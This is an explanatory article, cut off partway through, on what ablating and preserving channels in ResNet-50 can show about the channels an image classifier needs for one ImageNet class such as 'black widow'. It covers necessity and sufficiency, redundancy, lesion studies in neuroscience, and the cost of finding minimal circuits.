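# Removing and keeping channels to find out what an image classifier needs for one ImageNet class

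## Channels, classes and the two tests

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. ResNet-50, a neural network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, chooses among 1,000 labels, including "black widow", the spider. The network has about fifty layers, each with dozens or hundreds of parallel channels. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) asked which of those channels matter for the black widow label. They switched off the channels in a layer that looked most important for black widows and measured how often the network still labeled black widows correctly. In a second test, they left those channels on and switched off the rest of the layer.

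Ablation switches off the chosen channels, and researchers usually treat it as a test of which channels the network needs to recognize the class. Preservation keeps only the chosen channels, and researchers usually treat it as a test of whether those channels are enough. How far these interpretations hold depends on the network, the photographs and the procedure.

### From pixels to 1,000 scores

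A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, its filters, across this input. At each position a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. In ResNet-50 that function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Leaving out a normalisation step that comes in between, the output of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

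$$h_{k,i,j} = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} F_{k,c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $F_k$ the filter, $b_k$ its constant and $\sigma$ the ReLU. The sum over $c$ matters for everything that follows. A filter has a separate slice of weights for each input grid and adds the results together, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains, so a single filter can draw on every output of the layer before it.

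Each filter in a layer produces one grid of outputs, called a feature map or channel, so a layer with 256 filters has 256 channels. Papers also call a channel a "unit", "filter" or "neuron", though "neuron" sometimes means a single position in the grid. A filter keeps the same weights as it slides across its input, so its channel responds to the same local pattern wherever it appears in the picture.

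ResNet-50 starts with a layer of 64 filters, followed by 16 blocks of three convolutional layers each, arranged in four groups. Each successive group outputs more channels on a coarser grid, from 256 channels on a 56 by 56 grid in the first group to 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid in the last.

Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), follows each convolution. It subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. These values are normally fixed after training. The next layer's weights are therefore suited to the range each channel had during training, and overriding a channel can push the network outside the conditions it was trained under.

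Each block also has a skip connection, a second route that carries the block's input around the three convolutions and adds it to what they produce:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here $x$ is the input to the block and $F(x)$ is the output of its convolutions. The block adds them channel by channel, then applies a ReLU. When a block changes the number of channels, a linear projection on the skip connection makes the sizes match. With plain skip connections, He and colleagues note, "all information is always passed through", and the convolutions only have to learn what to add.

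After the last block the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers $a_c$. The final layer then takes 1,000 weighted sums of them:

$$z_t = b_t + \sum_{c=1}^{2048} w_{t,c}\, a_c$$

The logit $z_t$ is the classifier's score for class $t$ before the last step turns the scores into probabilities. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the highest logit.

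### What class accuracy counts

The photographs come from ImageNet, a labelled collection used for a yearly recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The commonly used version has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. Each image has one correct label. The labels for the separate test set are not public, so researchers measure accuracy on the validation set.

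Class accuracy is the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly. With 50 black widow photographs, each one counts for two percentage points. If the network labels 40 of them correctly, its class accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of a little under 6 points as an estimate for black widow photographs in general. Comparing the same 50 images before and after an ablation removes some of the noise, but a change of one or two photographs is still weak evidence.

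The measure also ignores images of other classes that the network wrongly gives this label. A damaged network that called every photograph a black widow would score 100% on this class, which is one reason to check other classes in every test.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 labelling errors. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), experts on each animal group checked the 269 wild-animal classes of the validation set and judged 12.3% of the images mislabelled. In 16 classes, at least half the images were mislabelled. Black widow is not among the ten worst classes, which include the black-footed ferret at 98%. The original annotators were members of the public who only had to confirm a suggested label, and people recognise cats more reliably than ferrets.

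Correct labels do not remove the problem entirely. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate that 15% to 21% of validation images show objects from several classes, and found that 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires. A researcher who finds the channels that accuracy on "planetarium" depends on may have found mostly the channels for recognizing that building.

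### Removing channels and keeping them

Both tests use a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses a layer and ranks its channels by how important they seem for the target class, the class under test. The ranking can be based, for example, on how strongly each channel responds to the class or on an estimate of how much it raised the class's score. Melander and colleagues estimated these contributions for each channel and image, then used a small auxiliary network to group the channels into modes, which are weighted sets of channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, they chose the mode that best tracked the class across the validation images and ranked the channels by their weight in that mode.

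Next comes a cut-off, say the top 10%. Call the chosen channels $S$, and write $K$ for the kept set, the channels that stay intact. During the test the layer passes on

$$h'_c = \begin{cases} h_c & \text{if } c \in K \\ r_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_c$ is a replacement value, often zero, and the choice of it can change the result. Ablation keeps everything except $S$. Preservation sets $K = S$. In a layer of 1,024 channels, with $S$ as the top 102, ablation overrides 102 channels and preservation overrides 922, so preservation does far more damage to the layer at the same cut-off.

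The researcher then runs validation images through the altered network and measures accuracy again for the target class and one or more off-target classes. Melander and colleagues divided accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, because classes start at different accuracies. They repeated this over a range of cut-offs, with a randomly drawn off-target class for comparison. If the channels in $S$ served only black widows, ablation would lower accuracy on black widows and spare the other classes, while preservation would do the opposite. If ablation lowers accuracy equally for every class, the channels probably serve classes in general, or the damage has disrupted the whole network.

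A weakness of this design is that Melander and colleagues chose their modes on the validation set and also drew their test images from it. They used the class labels only to pick a mode, after the grouping was finished, so the advantage from reusing the set is probably small. Still, it would be cleaner to rank on one set of photographs and test on another.

### Why a strong response is not enough

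Overriding a channel is an intervention. The researcher changes only that channel and keeps the weights and photographs the same, so any difference in the labels comes from that change. Looking for channels that activate strongly for black widows is much easier, but it yields only a correlation. A channel may respond to the spider's dark body, or to the web behind it, even if later layers don't use the signal.

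The simple arithmetic of ResNet-50's final layer shows how a channel's strong response can fail to matter. Suppose a channel averages 3 on black widow photographs and close to 0 on all others. Judged by its responses, it is a nearly perfect black widow detector. If its weights for all classes are zero, setting the channel to zero changes nothing. If its weight is 0.5 for every spider class, including black widow, and zero for the rest, removing it lowers all the spider logits by 1.5 and leaves their order unchanged. A photograph labelled "black widow" then keeps that label as long as every non-spider class was more than 1.5 behind. If the channel's weight for black widow is −0.5, removing it raises the black widow logit by 1.5.

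A channel in an earlier layer affects the logit through more layers, with a nonlinear ReLU at each step, but the same possibilities remain. Melander and colleagues describe them with two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is the input it is sensitive to, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Activations reveal only the receptive field. They are never negative after a ReLU, so their sign doesn't show whether a channel raises or lowers the logit.

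### The precedent in brain research

Neurologists faced this problem first, and in the nineteenth century Broca and Wernicke linked language to particular areas of the brain by studying patients with damage there. The best-known case of the twentieth century is the patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after an operation that removed mainly his hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied him, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial part in acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts the case and says this approach provides a causal link that other methods lack. It calls the approach only quasi-experimental, though, because a patient's brain may have been unusual before the damage.

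The off-target class also has a precedent in lesion research. Lesion researchers look for a dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but not function B. According to *Methods matter*, their case is stronger when damage to a second area impairs B but not A. The equivalent for a classifier would be one set of channels whose removal makes the network worse at recognizing black widows but not pandas, and another set whose removal makes it worse at recognizing pandas but not black widows.

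Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) explicitly applied the method to artificial networks in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They disabled groups of filters in VGG-19, an older network without skip connections, and measured the effect on each ImageNet class. Lesions are far easier to study in a network than in a person because the experimenter can choose the exact lesion, undo it, and show the same photographs before and after. The network also doesn't recover on its own, because its weights stay fixed. Preservation has no ready clinical counterpart, since nobody can silence a whole brain area except for a few chosen cells and then test what the patient can recognize.

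*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes Grobstein's argument that damage to one part of the nervous system can change how a distant part behaves, so that circuitry capable of a function no longer performs it. Similarly, ablating channels in a classifier alters the input to every later layer, and this disturbance may cause some of the lost accuracy.

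### One layer, and the routes around it

Each test covers one layer of one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so channel 369 in one copy of ResNet-50 has no particular relation to channel 369 in a separately trained copy. We therefore can't directly use a set of channels found in one copy to choose which channels to remove from another. Even within one copy, the result for one layer may not hold for the next.

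Skip connections complicate matters further. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted parts of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they removed any one layer from a 15-layer VGG-type network, accuracy fell to chance. Removing one block's convolutions from a 110-layer residual network, but keeping the skip connection, hardly changed accuracy, apart from modest losses at the blocks that shrink the grid. Results were similar for a 200-layer residual network on ImageNet. Their explanation is that data can go through each block's convolutions or around them, so $n$ blocks offer $2^n$ routes, and deleting one block still leaves half of them.

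It therefore matters where in a block the researcher overrides channels. If the channels are inside the convolutional branch, the block's input still bypasses them through the skip connection, so a small effect may only mean that the information travelled that way. If they are at the block's output, after the addition, the skip connection no longer bypasses them, because both routes through the next block start from the altered channels. Even so, the next block can add something new to a channel that the researcher has set to zero.

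Melander and colleagues found the same issue in ViT-B, a vision transformer. This is a different type of image network, but it also adds each block's output to a running total. Removing an entire attention or MLP layer, the two kinds of processing inside a block, reduced the network's performance by only about 10%. They expected accuracy to reach zero only when they removed everything after the addition.

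## What removal and retention can prove

Ablation and preservation both leave some channels in a layer intact and override the others, so one function can describe the results of both. Let $N$ be all the channels in the layer, and let $v(K)$ be class accuracy when only the channels in $K$ are intact. The unaltered network has accuracy $v(N)$. Ablating a set $S$ measures $v(N \setminus S)$, where $N \setminus S$ is the set of channels not in $S$, and preserving $S$ measures $v(S)$.

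Removing $S$ is therefore the same experiment as keeping its complement. For example, ablating the top 102 channels in a layer of 1,024 also tests keeping only the other 922.

A layer of 1,024 channels has $2^{1024}$ possible kept sets, a number with 309 digits. A paired test at one cut-off measures $v$ for only two of them, so what it can prove about $S$ depends on how much those two values constrain the values for the other sets.

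### Setting a threshold

Accuracy seldom stays exactly where it was or drops exactly to zero, so "necessary" and "sufficient" both need a stated level $\theta$:

$$K \text{ is sufficient if } v(K) \ge \theta, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } v(N \setminus S) < \theta$$

If both definitions use the same $\theta$, a set is necessary exactly when its complement is not sufficient. A researcher can also choose two different thresholds. Suppose the intact network labels 80% of black widows correctly, and the researcher requires at least 70% accuracy from a sufficient set and less than 10% after the removal of a necessary one. If removing $S$ leaves 40% accuracy, the result shows neither that the network needs $S$ nor that it can do without it, and the accuracy itself is more informative than the label "necessary" or "sufficient".

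Whether a set of channels counts as necessary can also depend on the value that replaces them. A set may be necessary when its channels are replaced with zero but unnecessary when each is replaced with its own average.

### Why necessary sets overlap sufficient ones

Suppose that $v$ is monotone, meaning that adding channels never lowers it: $v(K') \ge v(K)$ whenever $K'$ contains $K$. Then a set is necessary exactly when it shares at least one channel with every sufficient set.

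If extra channels never lower accuracy, a necessary set $S$ must share at least one channel with every sufficient set. If some sufficient set $K$ shared no channel with $S$, all of $K$ would remain after the ablation of $S$. Accuracy would then be at least $v(K)$, which is at or above $\theta$, so $S$ would not be necessary. Conversely, a set $S$ that overlaps every sufficient set is necessary, even if extra channels sometimes lower accuracy. Its complement does not overlap it, so the complement cannot be sufficient, and accuracy falls below $\theta$ when $S$ is removed.

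A single channel is necessary only if it belongs to every sufficient set. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to causes of disease. *Health and Disease Are Dynamic Complex-Adaptive States Implications for Practice and Research* traces this rule to a model that Rothman published in 1976. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defines a group of neurons as a "vital set" if it overlaps every sub-circuit that can produce the full circuit's behaviour.

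When channels are redundant, the smallest necessary set may be much larger than the smallest sufficient one. If a layer contains 20 separate groups of channels and any one group is enough for recognition, a necessary set has to include at least one channel from each group.

### What changes when channels suppress one another

Suppose a layer has three channels, $a$, $b$ and $s$, each with output 1 on a black widow photograph. The black widow logit is $5a + 3b - 3s$, and the best rival class has a logit of 4. With all three channels intact, black widow wins by 5 to 4. Removing $b$ lowers the black widow logit to 2 and the network gets the photograph wrong, so the set $\{b\}$ is necessary. Keeping only $a$ gives a logit of 5, which is enough to win, so the set $\{a\}$ is sufficient. The necessary set and the sufficient set have no channel in common.

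The overlap result fails here because adding $s$ to $a$ does harm. The network needs $b$ only to cancel $s$, so removing both $b$ and $s$ does no harm.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a similar example built from exclusive-or, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component of its toy network carries the right answer, and two others carry identical copies of an irrelevant signal. The copies cancel, so removing either one spoils the output and removing both restores it. Someone who removed components one at a time would conclude that all three were necessary, even though the first produces the right output by itself.

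Suppression of this kind is common in trained classifiers. Melander and colleagues found both negative and positive contributions throughout ResNet-50. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the output at some positions tended to strongly lower it at others. This link was weaker in later layers.

The final layer shows why the assumption that keeping extra channels never reduces the margin could hardly hold exactly. When removed channels are set to zero, keeping channel $c$ adds $(w_{t,c} - w_{r,c})\,a_c$ to the margin of class $t$ over rival $r$. For the assumption to hold on black widow photographs with tarantula as the rival, every active channel must have at least as large a weight for black widow as for tarantula. On tarantula photographs, every active channel must have at least as large a weight for tarantula. A channel active on both kinds of photograph would therefore need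 equal weights for the two classes, so it couldn't help tell them apart.

A smaller margin does not always change the label, so $v$ may still be close to monotone over the sets a researcher tries. If accuracy rises as the researcher removes more channels, that is a clear sign that $v$ is not close to monotone over those sets.

### Three small cases

Even without such cancellation inside the class's own score, the two tests can give quite different results for channels that look alike. In each case below, two channels each output 1 when intact and 0 when overridden, and the network predicts "black widow" if that class's logit exceeds the rival's.

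- **Weak rival:** the black widow logit is $3a + 3b$ and the rival's is 2.
- **Strong rival:** the black widow logit is again $3a + 3b$, but the rival's is 4.
- **Suppressed rival:** the black widow logit is $3a$ and the rival's is $5 - 4c$.

| Channels kept | Weak rival | Strong rival | Suppressed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 to 2, right | 6 to 4, right | 3 to 1, right |
| Only $a$ | 3 to 2, right | 3 to 4, wrong | 3 to 5, wrong |
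| Only the other one | 3 to 2, right | 3 to 4, wrong | 0 to 1, wrong |
| Neither | 0 to 2, wrong | 0 to 4, wrong | 0 to 5, wrong |

Against the weak rival, either channel alone is sufficient for the black widow label, so neither is necessary, but removing both changes the label. A study that removed one channel at a time would find no change and might dismiss both, even though together they supply the entire black widow score.

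Against the strong rival, each channel is necessary and neither is sufficient. The channels are unchanged, including their outputs and their weights for black widow, and only the rival is stronger. Whether the network needs a channel therefore depends partly on the photograph. To recognize a black widow that looks rather like a tarantula, the network may need channels that it can do without on an easier picture.

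In the example with the suppressed rival, channel $c$ adds nothing to the black widow logit, which stays at 3 when $c$ is removed. But the rival's logit rises from 1 to 5 and the rival wins, so $c$ is necessary. Melander and colleagues chose $S$ using contributions to the top logit, which on a correctly labelled photograph is the logit of the correct class. By that measure $c$ contributes zero, so a ranking based on it could leave $c$ out of $S$ even though the label depends on it. Ranking channels by their effect on the margin would identify $c$, since removing it changes the margin from 2 to −2.

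### Causes that ablation misses

The weak-rival case is an example of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Philosophers discuss it as a problem for the counterfactual theory of causation, associated with David Lewis, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so by this criterion the shattering depended on neither rock.

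Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers face the same difficulty, because ablation directly applies the counterfactual criterion. Removing components one at a time will systematically miss redundant ones. Mueller doesn't think a quicker search justifies missing them. If networks encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, the search will miss those kinds more often.

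A related pattern is preemption. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's reaches the same spot. Stopping Suzy would not save the bottle, because Billy's rock would then break it. In a network, a backup component may affect the output only once the main one is gone. Researchers have found such backups in language models. To find one, they have to ablate the main component and then repeat the search. With two simultaneous causes, the first search may not identify any component to ablate.

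It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that, at the time of writing, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that effects in networks are often additive, so that each component makes a measurable difference. The weak-rival case is additive in this way. Removing $a$ leaves the label unchanged but cuts the margin from 4 to 1, which anyone recording margins would notice. For the two channels to be redundant by that measure too, the black widow logit would have to level off, for example as $3\min(a+b,\,1)$, which stays at 3 until both channels are gone. Class accuracy can't distinguish the additive version from the saturated one, so it makes channels look more redundant than they are.

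Mueller suggests two remedies. The first is to ablate combinations of components, in practice with a greedy search that adds one at a time, because there are too many combinations to test them all. The second is to set a component to a high value when it is normally inactive, as well as silencing it when it is active. Against the weak rival, switching on either channel while both are off would restore the label, revealing an effect that single ablations had missed.

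Necessity doesn't always carry across layers. Suppose a hiker sees a boulder coming, ducks, and lives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, a channel in layer 10 may be necessary for the activity of a channel in layer 30, and the layer-30 channel may be necessary for the label, without the layer-10 channel being necessary for the label. This can happen if the layer-10 channel also creates the disturbance that the layer-30 channel corrects. A researcher who finds a necessary set of channels in each of several layers therefore can't join them into a single pathway without testing the pathway itself.

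### Four possible results

If a researcher uses one threshold for both tests on a set $S$, there are four possible results.

| Accuracy without $S$ | Accuracy with only $S$ | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | At or above it | The network needs something in $S$, and $S$ is enough without the rest of the layer | Which channels in $S$ matter, and whether fewer would do |
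| At or above it | At or above it | $S$ and its complement are each enough | Whether the intact network relies on one, the other or both |
| Below threshold | Below threshold | The network needs something in $S$ and something outside it | Whether $S$ is specific to this class |
| At or above it | Below threshold | The rest of the layer is enough without $S$, and $S$ is not enough alone | Whether $S$ contributes when everything is intact |

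A large enough set $S$ gets the result in the top row, the one researchers hope for, almost automatically. For example, the complete layer is sufficient because keeping all of it changes nothing, and it is also necessary if overriding every channel ruins recognition. The size of $S$ is therefore part of the finding. A set of 20 channels that gives this result is much more informative than a set of 800.

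By the complement identity, if $S$ gives the result in the top row, its complement gives the result in the bottom row. Testing the complement separately therefore adds no information.

$S$ can contribute to the classification even when it gives the bottom-row result. Suppose three channels each add 3 to the black widow logit, and a rival class has a logit of 4. Removing one channel leaves 6 against 4, and keeping only that channel gives 3 against 4, so each channel on its own gives the bottom-row result while supplying a third of the score. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, which *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* explains as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Here the sufficient condition is any pair of channels. One channel is not enough, but the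 pair fails without it, and the pair is unnecessary because the network could have used a different one.

When both accuracies fall below the threshold, $S$ may contain channels that every class needs, or preserving only $S$ may have damaged the network too much. If ablating $S$ doesn't harm accuracy on the off-target classes, the failure of preservation shows only that recognizing black widows also requires channels outside $S$.

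### Photographs that depend on different channels

Class accuracy averages over photographs that may have little in common. Suppose 25 of the 50 black widow photographs show the spider's underside and 25 show it in a web, and that the network recognises the first group through channel $a$ alone and the second through channel $b$ alone. Removing either channel takes accuracy from 100% to 50%. With a threshold of 60%, both channels are necessary for the class and only the pair is sufficient. The table of results would be the same as for the strong rival, where every photograph needs both channels, even though each photograph here needs only one.

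The average can also hide a strong dependence. If three photographs depend completely on a channel, removing it lowers class accuracy by only 6 points, which most thresholds would ignore. In the "planetarium" class, by contrast, if only the 34 photographs of the Buenos Aires building needed a set of channels, that set would count as necessary, because removing it would leave at most 32% accuracy.

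Gains and losses can cancel as well. Imagine that 40 of the 50 photographs have the right label before an ablation. Afterwards 10 of those are wrong, but 4 that were wrong are now right. Accuracy has gone from 80% to 68%, or 85% of its former value, while a quarter of the correct labels depended on the channels that were removed. That quarter corresponds to a quantity that Judea Pearl calls the probability of necessary causation, defined in *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* as

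$$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid Y = 1,\, X = 1)$$

Here $X = 1$ means that the factor was present, $Y = 1$ that the outcome occurred, and $Y_0$ is what would have happened without the factor. Ecologists have to estimate $Y_0$ because they can't observe the same herd over the same years both with and without the factor. With a classifier, a researcher can run each photograph with and without the channels and count the results. Recording the result for each photograph takes almost no extra effort, and it lets the researcher check whether two ablations impair classification of the same photographs.

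Results for individual photographs apply only to those photographs. Hadad and colleagues require more: a kept set's outputs must stay within a tolerance of the full network's for every input in a continuous region around each test image. They prove this with verification software, which computes bounds on the outputs instead of sampling inputs. On the standard vision models they tested, even tiny changes to the input pushed the outputs of sets found by ordinary sampling outside the tolerance. This standard is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same, so a set that fails it may still be good enough for class accuracy.

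### The dispute in biology

The terms for the two tests, "necessary" and "sufficient", come with an older argument about neurons. *The command neuron concept*, a 1978 article, proposed that a command neuron, a cell that triggers a whole behaviour, should be both necessary and sufficient for starting it. An experimenter would remove the cell and check that the usual stimulus no longer produced the behaviour, then fire the cell in its normal pattern and check that the complete behaviour followed. The article also allowed for a "command system", a group of cells that meets both criteria when its individual members do not.

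An experimenter who fires a neuron in an animal supplies the activity and leaves the other neurons intact, whereas preserving a channel removes the rest of the layer and lets the photograph supply the activity. A closer equivalent to firing a neuron would be to force a channel to a high value on photographs of pandas and check whether the network classified them as "black widow". A channel could easily pass that test and fail preservation, because the intact rest of the layer may contribute much to the classification.

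Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objected that neuroscientists were treating such results as explanations. A "sufficient" circuit is enough only under the experimenter's conditions, and a "necessary" one may be dispensable under others. He also pointed out that most of these claims hold only after averaging over trials and animals. On his account, experimenters learn how to produce or block a behaviour but may still not know why it occurs.

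In *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) objected to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In formal logic, a necessary and sufficient condition is equivalent to the thing it defines. For example, every square has four equal sides and four equal angles, and every polygon with four equal sides and four equal angles is a square. Removing a neuron and firing it are different experiments, and success in both does not establish such an equivalence. They proposed "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, but mainly advised researchers to spell out the limits of each experiment.

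Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use the words as shorthand for the results of taking a gene's function away and adding it, and that nobody mistakes this for a definition. They thought the proposed synonyms were no more precise. But they agreed with the critics on several points. A removal that has no effect is hard to interpret, because another component may have compensated. When an experiment manipulates a population of neurons, different neurons may account for the necessity result and the sufficiency result, so Anderson and Sternberg recommended saying that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population".

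That last qualification applies to a set of channels, within limits set by the overlap result. If adding channels never hurts, any part of $S$ whose removal alone changes the label must share a channel with any part that can preserve the label by itself. If channels suppress one another, the two parts may have no channels in common, as with $b$ and $a$ in the example with $s$.

Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish permissive from instructive roles. Petrol is permissive because a car needs it to run but doesn't go faster with a fuller tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so removal can't separate the two roles. Ablation has the same limit in a classifier, where a channel that only keeps later layers working in their usual range could look as important as one that identifies the spider. Turning channels up as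 well as off would help tell the roles apart.

Despite the argument over the terms "necessary" and "sufficient", they still appear regularly in neuroscience papers, as Grace Lindsay notes in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. She argues that sufficiency is always conditional. Part of her concern is that experimenters rarely know the state of the circuits between the neurons they activate and the behaviour. People who study classifiers don't have that excuse, because they can record every value in the network and state exactly which photographs, replacement values and intact channels a claim of sufficiency assumes.

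### The cost of finding a smallest set

A researcher can show that a set of channels is sufficient with one test, but showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set. A layer of 1,024 channels has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ subsets of ten channels. The number of tests needed therefore depends heavily on how the researcher defines "minimal".

The version that takes the least computation to find is the quasi-minimal circuit, which *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines as a circuit that works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A binary search can find one. If the channels were removed one at a time, in any order, the network would pass the test at the start and fail it at the end, so at some point a single removal would turn a pass into a failure. Testing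 the halfway point shows which half to search next, and ten such tests are enough for 1,024 channels. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of channels that do nothing.

Hadad and colleagues order the stronger versions from weakest to strongest. In a locally minimal set, removing any one channel causes a failure. Finding such a set can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of channels, or about a million for this layer. In a subset-minimal set, removing any group of channels also causes a failure, which excludes cases like the two cancelling copies. The strongest version is the set with the fewest channels of all.

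If adding channels never hurts, one pass through the layer, with 1,024 tests, leaves a set from which no channel or group can be removed, because a channel needed in a large set is still needed after others are removed. Testing the channels in a different order may still leave a different set of a different size. Against the weak rival, trying to remove $a$ first leaves $\{b\}$, and trying to remove $b$ first leaves $\{a\}$.

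Finding the smallest set is hard even in much simpler settings. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the corresponding problem for inputs, which is to find the smallest group of input features that fixes a model's answer whatever values the others take. For a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum with a cut-off, we can rank the features by importance and take them from the top until the answer is fixed. For networks with several layers, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

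The perceptron result shows when it is safe to rank channels by how much each contributes. For one photograph and one rival class, the margin in ResNet-50's final layer is a weighted sum of the channels, so keeping those that add most to it and setting the others to zero gives the smallest sufficient set. This is no longer guaranteed with 50 photographs and 999 rival classes, or with channels from an earlier layer.

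*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that part of the task of understanding circuits remains computationally hard even under idealised conditions, and that no efficient method can guarantee even a nearly correct answer. These results concern the worst case over all networks of a given type. A particular trained classifier may be much easier to analyse, and a good heuristic may find its smallest sufficient set even if no one can prove that the set is the smallest. When a set of 102 channels passes a preservation test, the smallest sufficient set has at most 102 channels, but the test puts no lower limit on its size.

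## Experiments that only remove channels

Much of the early evidence about channels and classes comes from experiments that only removed channels. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups switched off parts of trained classifiers and disagreed about whether a channel that responds mainly to one class matters more than one that responds to many. One reason was that some measured the damage across all classes and others class by class.

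### A number for selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each channel with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$s = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

They averaged the channel's output over its grid, then over the test images of each class. The highest class average is $\mu_{max}$, and $\mu_{-max}$ is the average over the other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class to 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

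A channel with an index near 1 can still get most of its activity from classes other than its top class. Rearranging the formula gives $\mu_{max}/\mu_{-max} = (1+s)/(1-s)$, so a channel with an index of 0.9 responds 19 times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. But ImageNet has 999 other classes, so if all classes have equally many images, less than 2% of the channel's total activity comes from the top class.

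In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found the same thing in AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012. AlexNet ends in fully connected layers, whose units each output a single number instead of a grid. In the last such layer before the class scores, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had an index above 0.9. One unit in the layer before it scored 0.92 and looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs didn't activate it, and more than 99% of the images above the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else showed something else. Gale and colleagues concluded that such units respond to features that are somewhat more common in one class.

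Morcos and colleagues knew that the index was imperfect, since a channel with a little information about every class scores low. They repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about the class from a channel's output, and got similar results.

### Selective channels and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They set one unit or channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose. The loss is a measure of error that also depends on how much probability the network gives the right label, and they measured it over all classes together.

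More selective channels did not seem to matter more, judging by how much removing them raised the loss. On the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective channels was also no more damaging than removing unselective ones.

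Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in a public summary, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats, were no more important than neurons with confusing responses. In the paper itself, Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, partly because networks trained with batch normalisation had less selective channels and also withstood removal better. This evidence is weak because batch normalisation changes much else about a network. Morcos and colleagues said that the question needed further work.

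Part of their main result follows from how they measured damage. After a ReLU, a channel with an index of exactly 1 outputs zero on every image of the other 999 classes, so setting it to zero doesn't affect how the network classifies those images. Even if the network then failed on every image of the channel's top class, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. An unselective channel is active for many classes, so removing it can lower accuracy on all of them. An average over 1,000 classes will therefore tend to make unselective channels look more important, even if some class depends entirely on a selective one.

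### Counting the damage class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. To remove a channel, they set its weights and bias to zero, which makes its output zero for every image. They measured accuracy separately for each class, using 50 validation images per class for ImageNet and 200 for Places.

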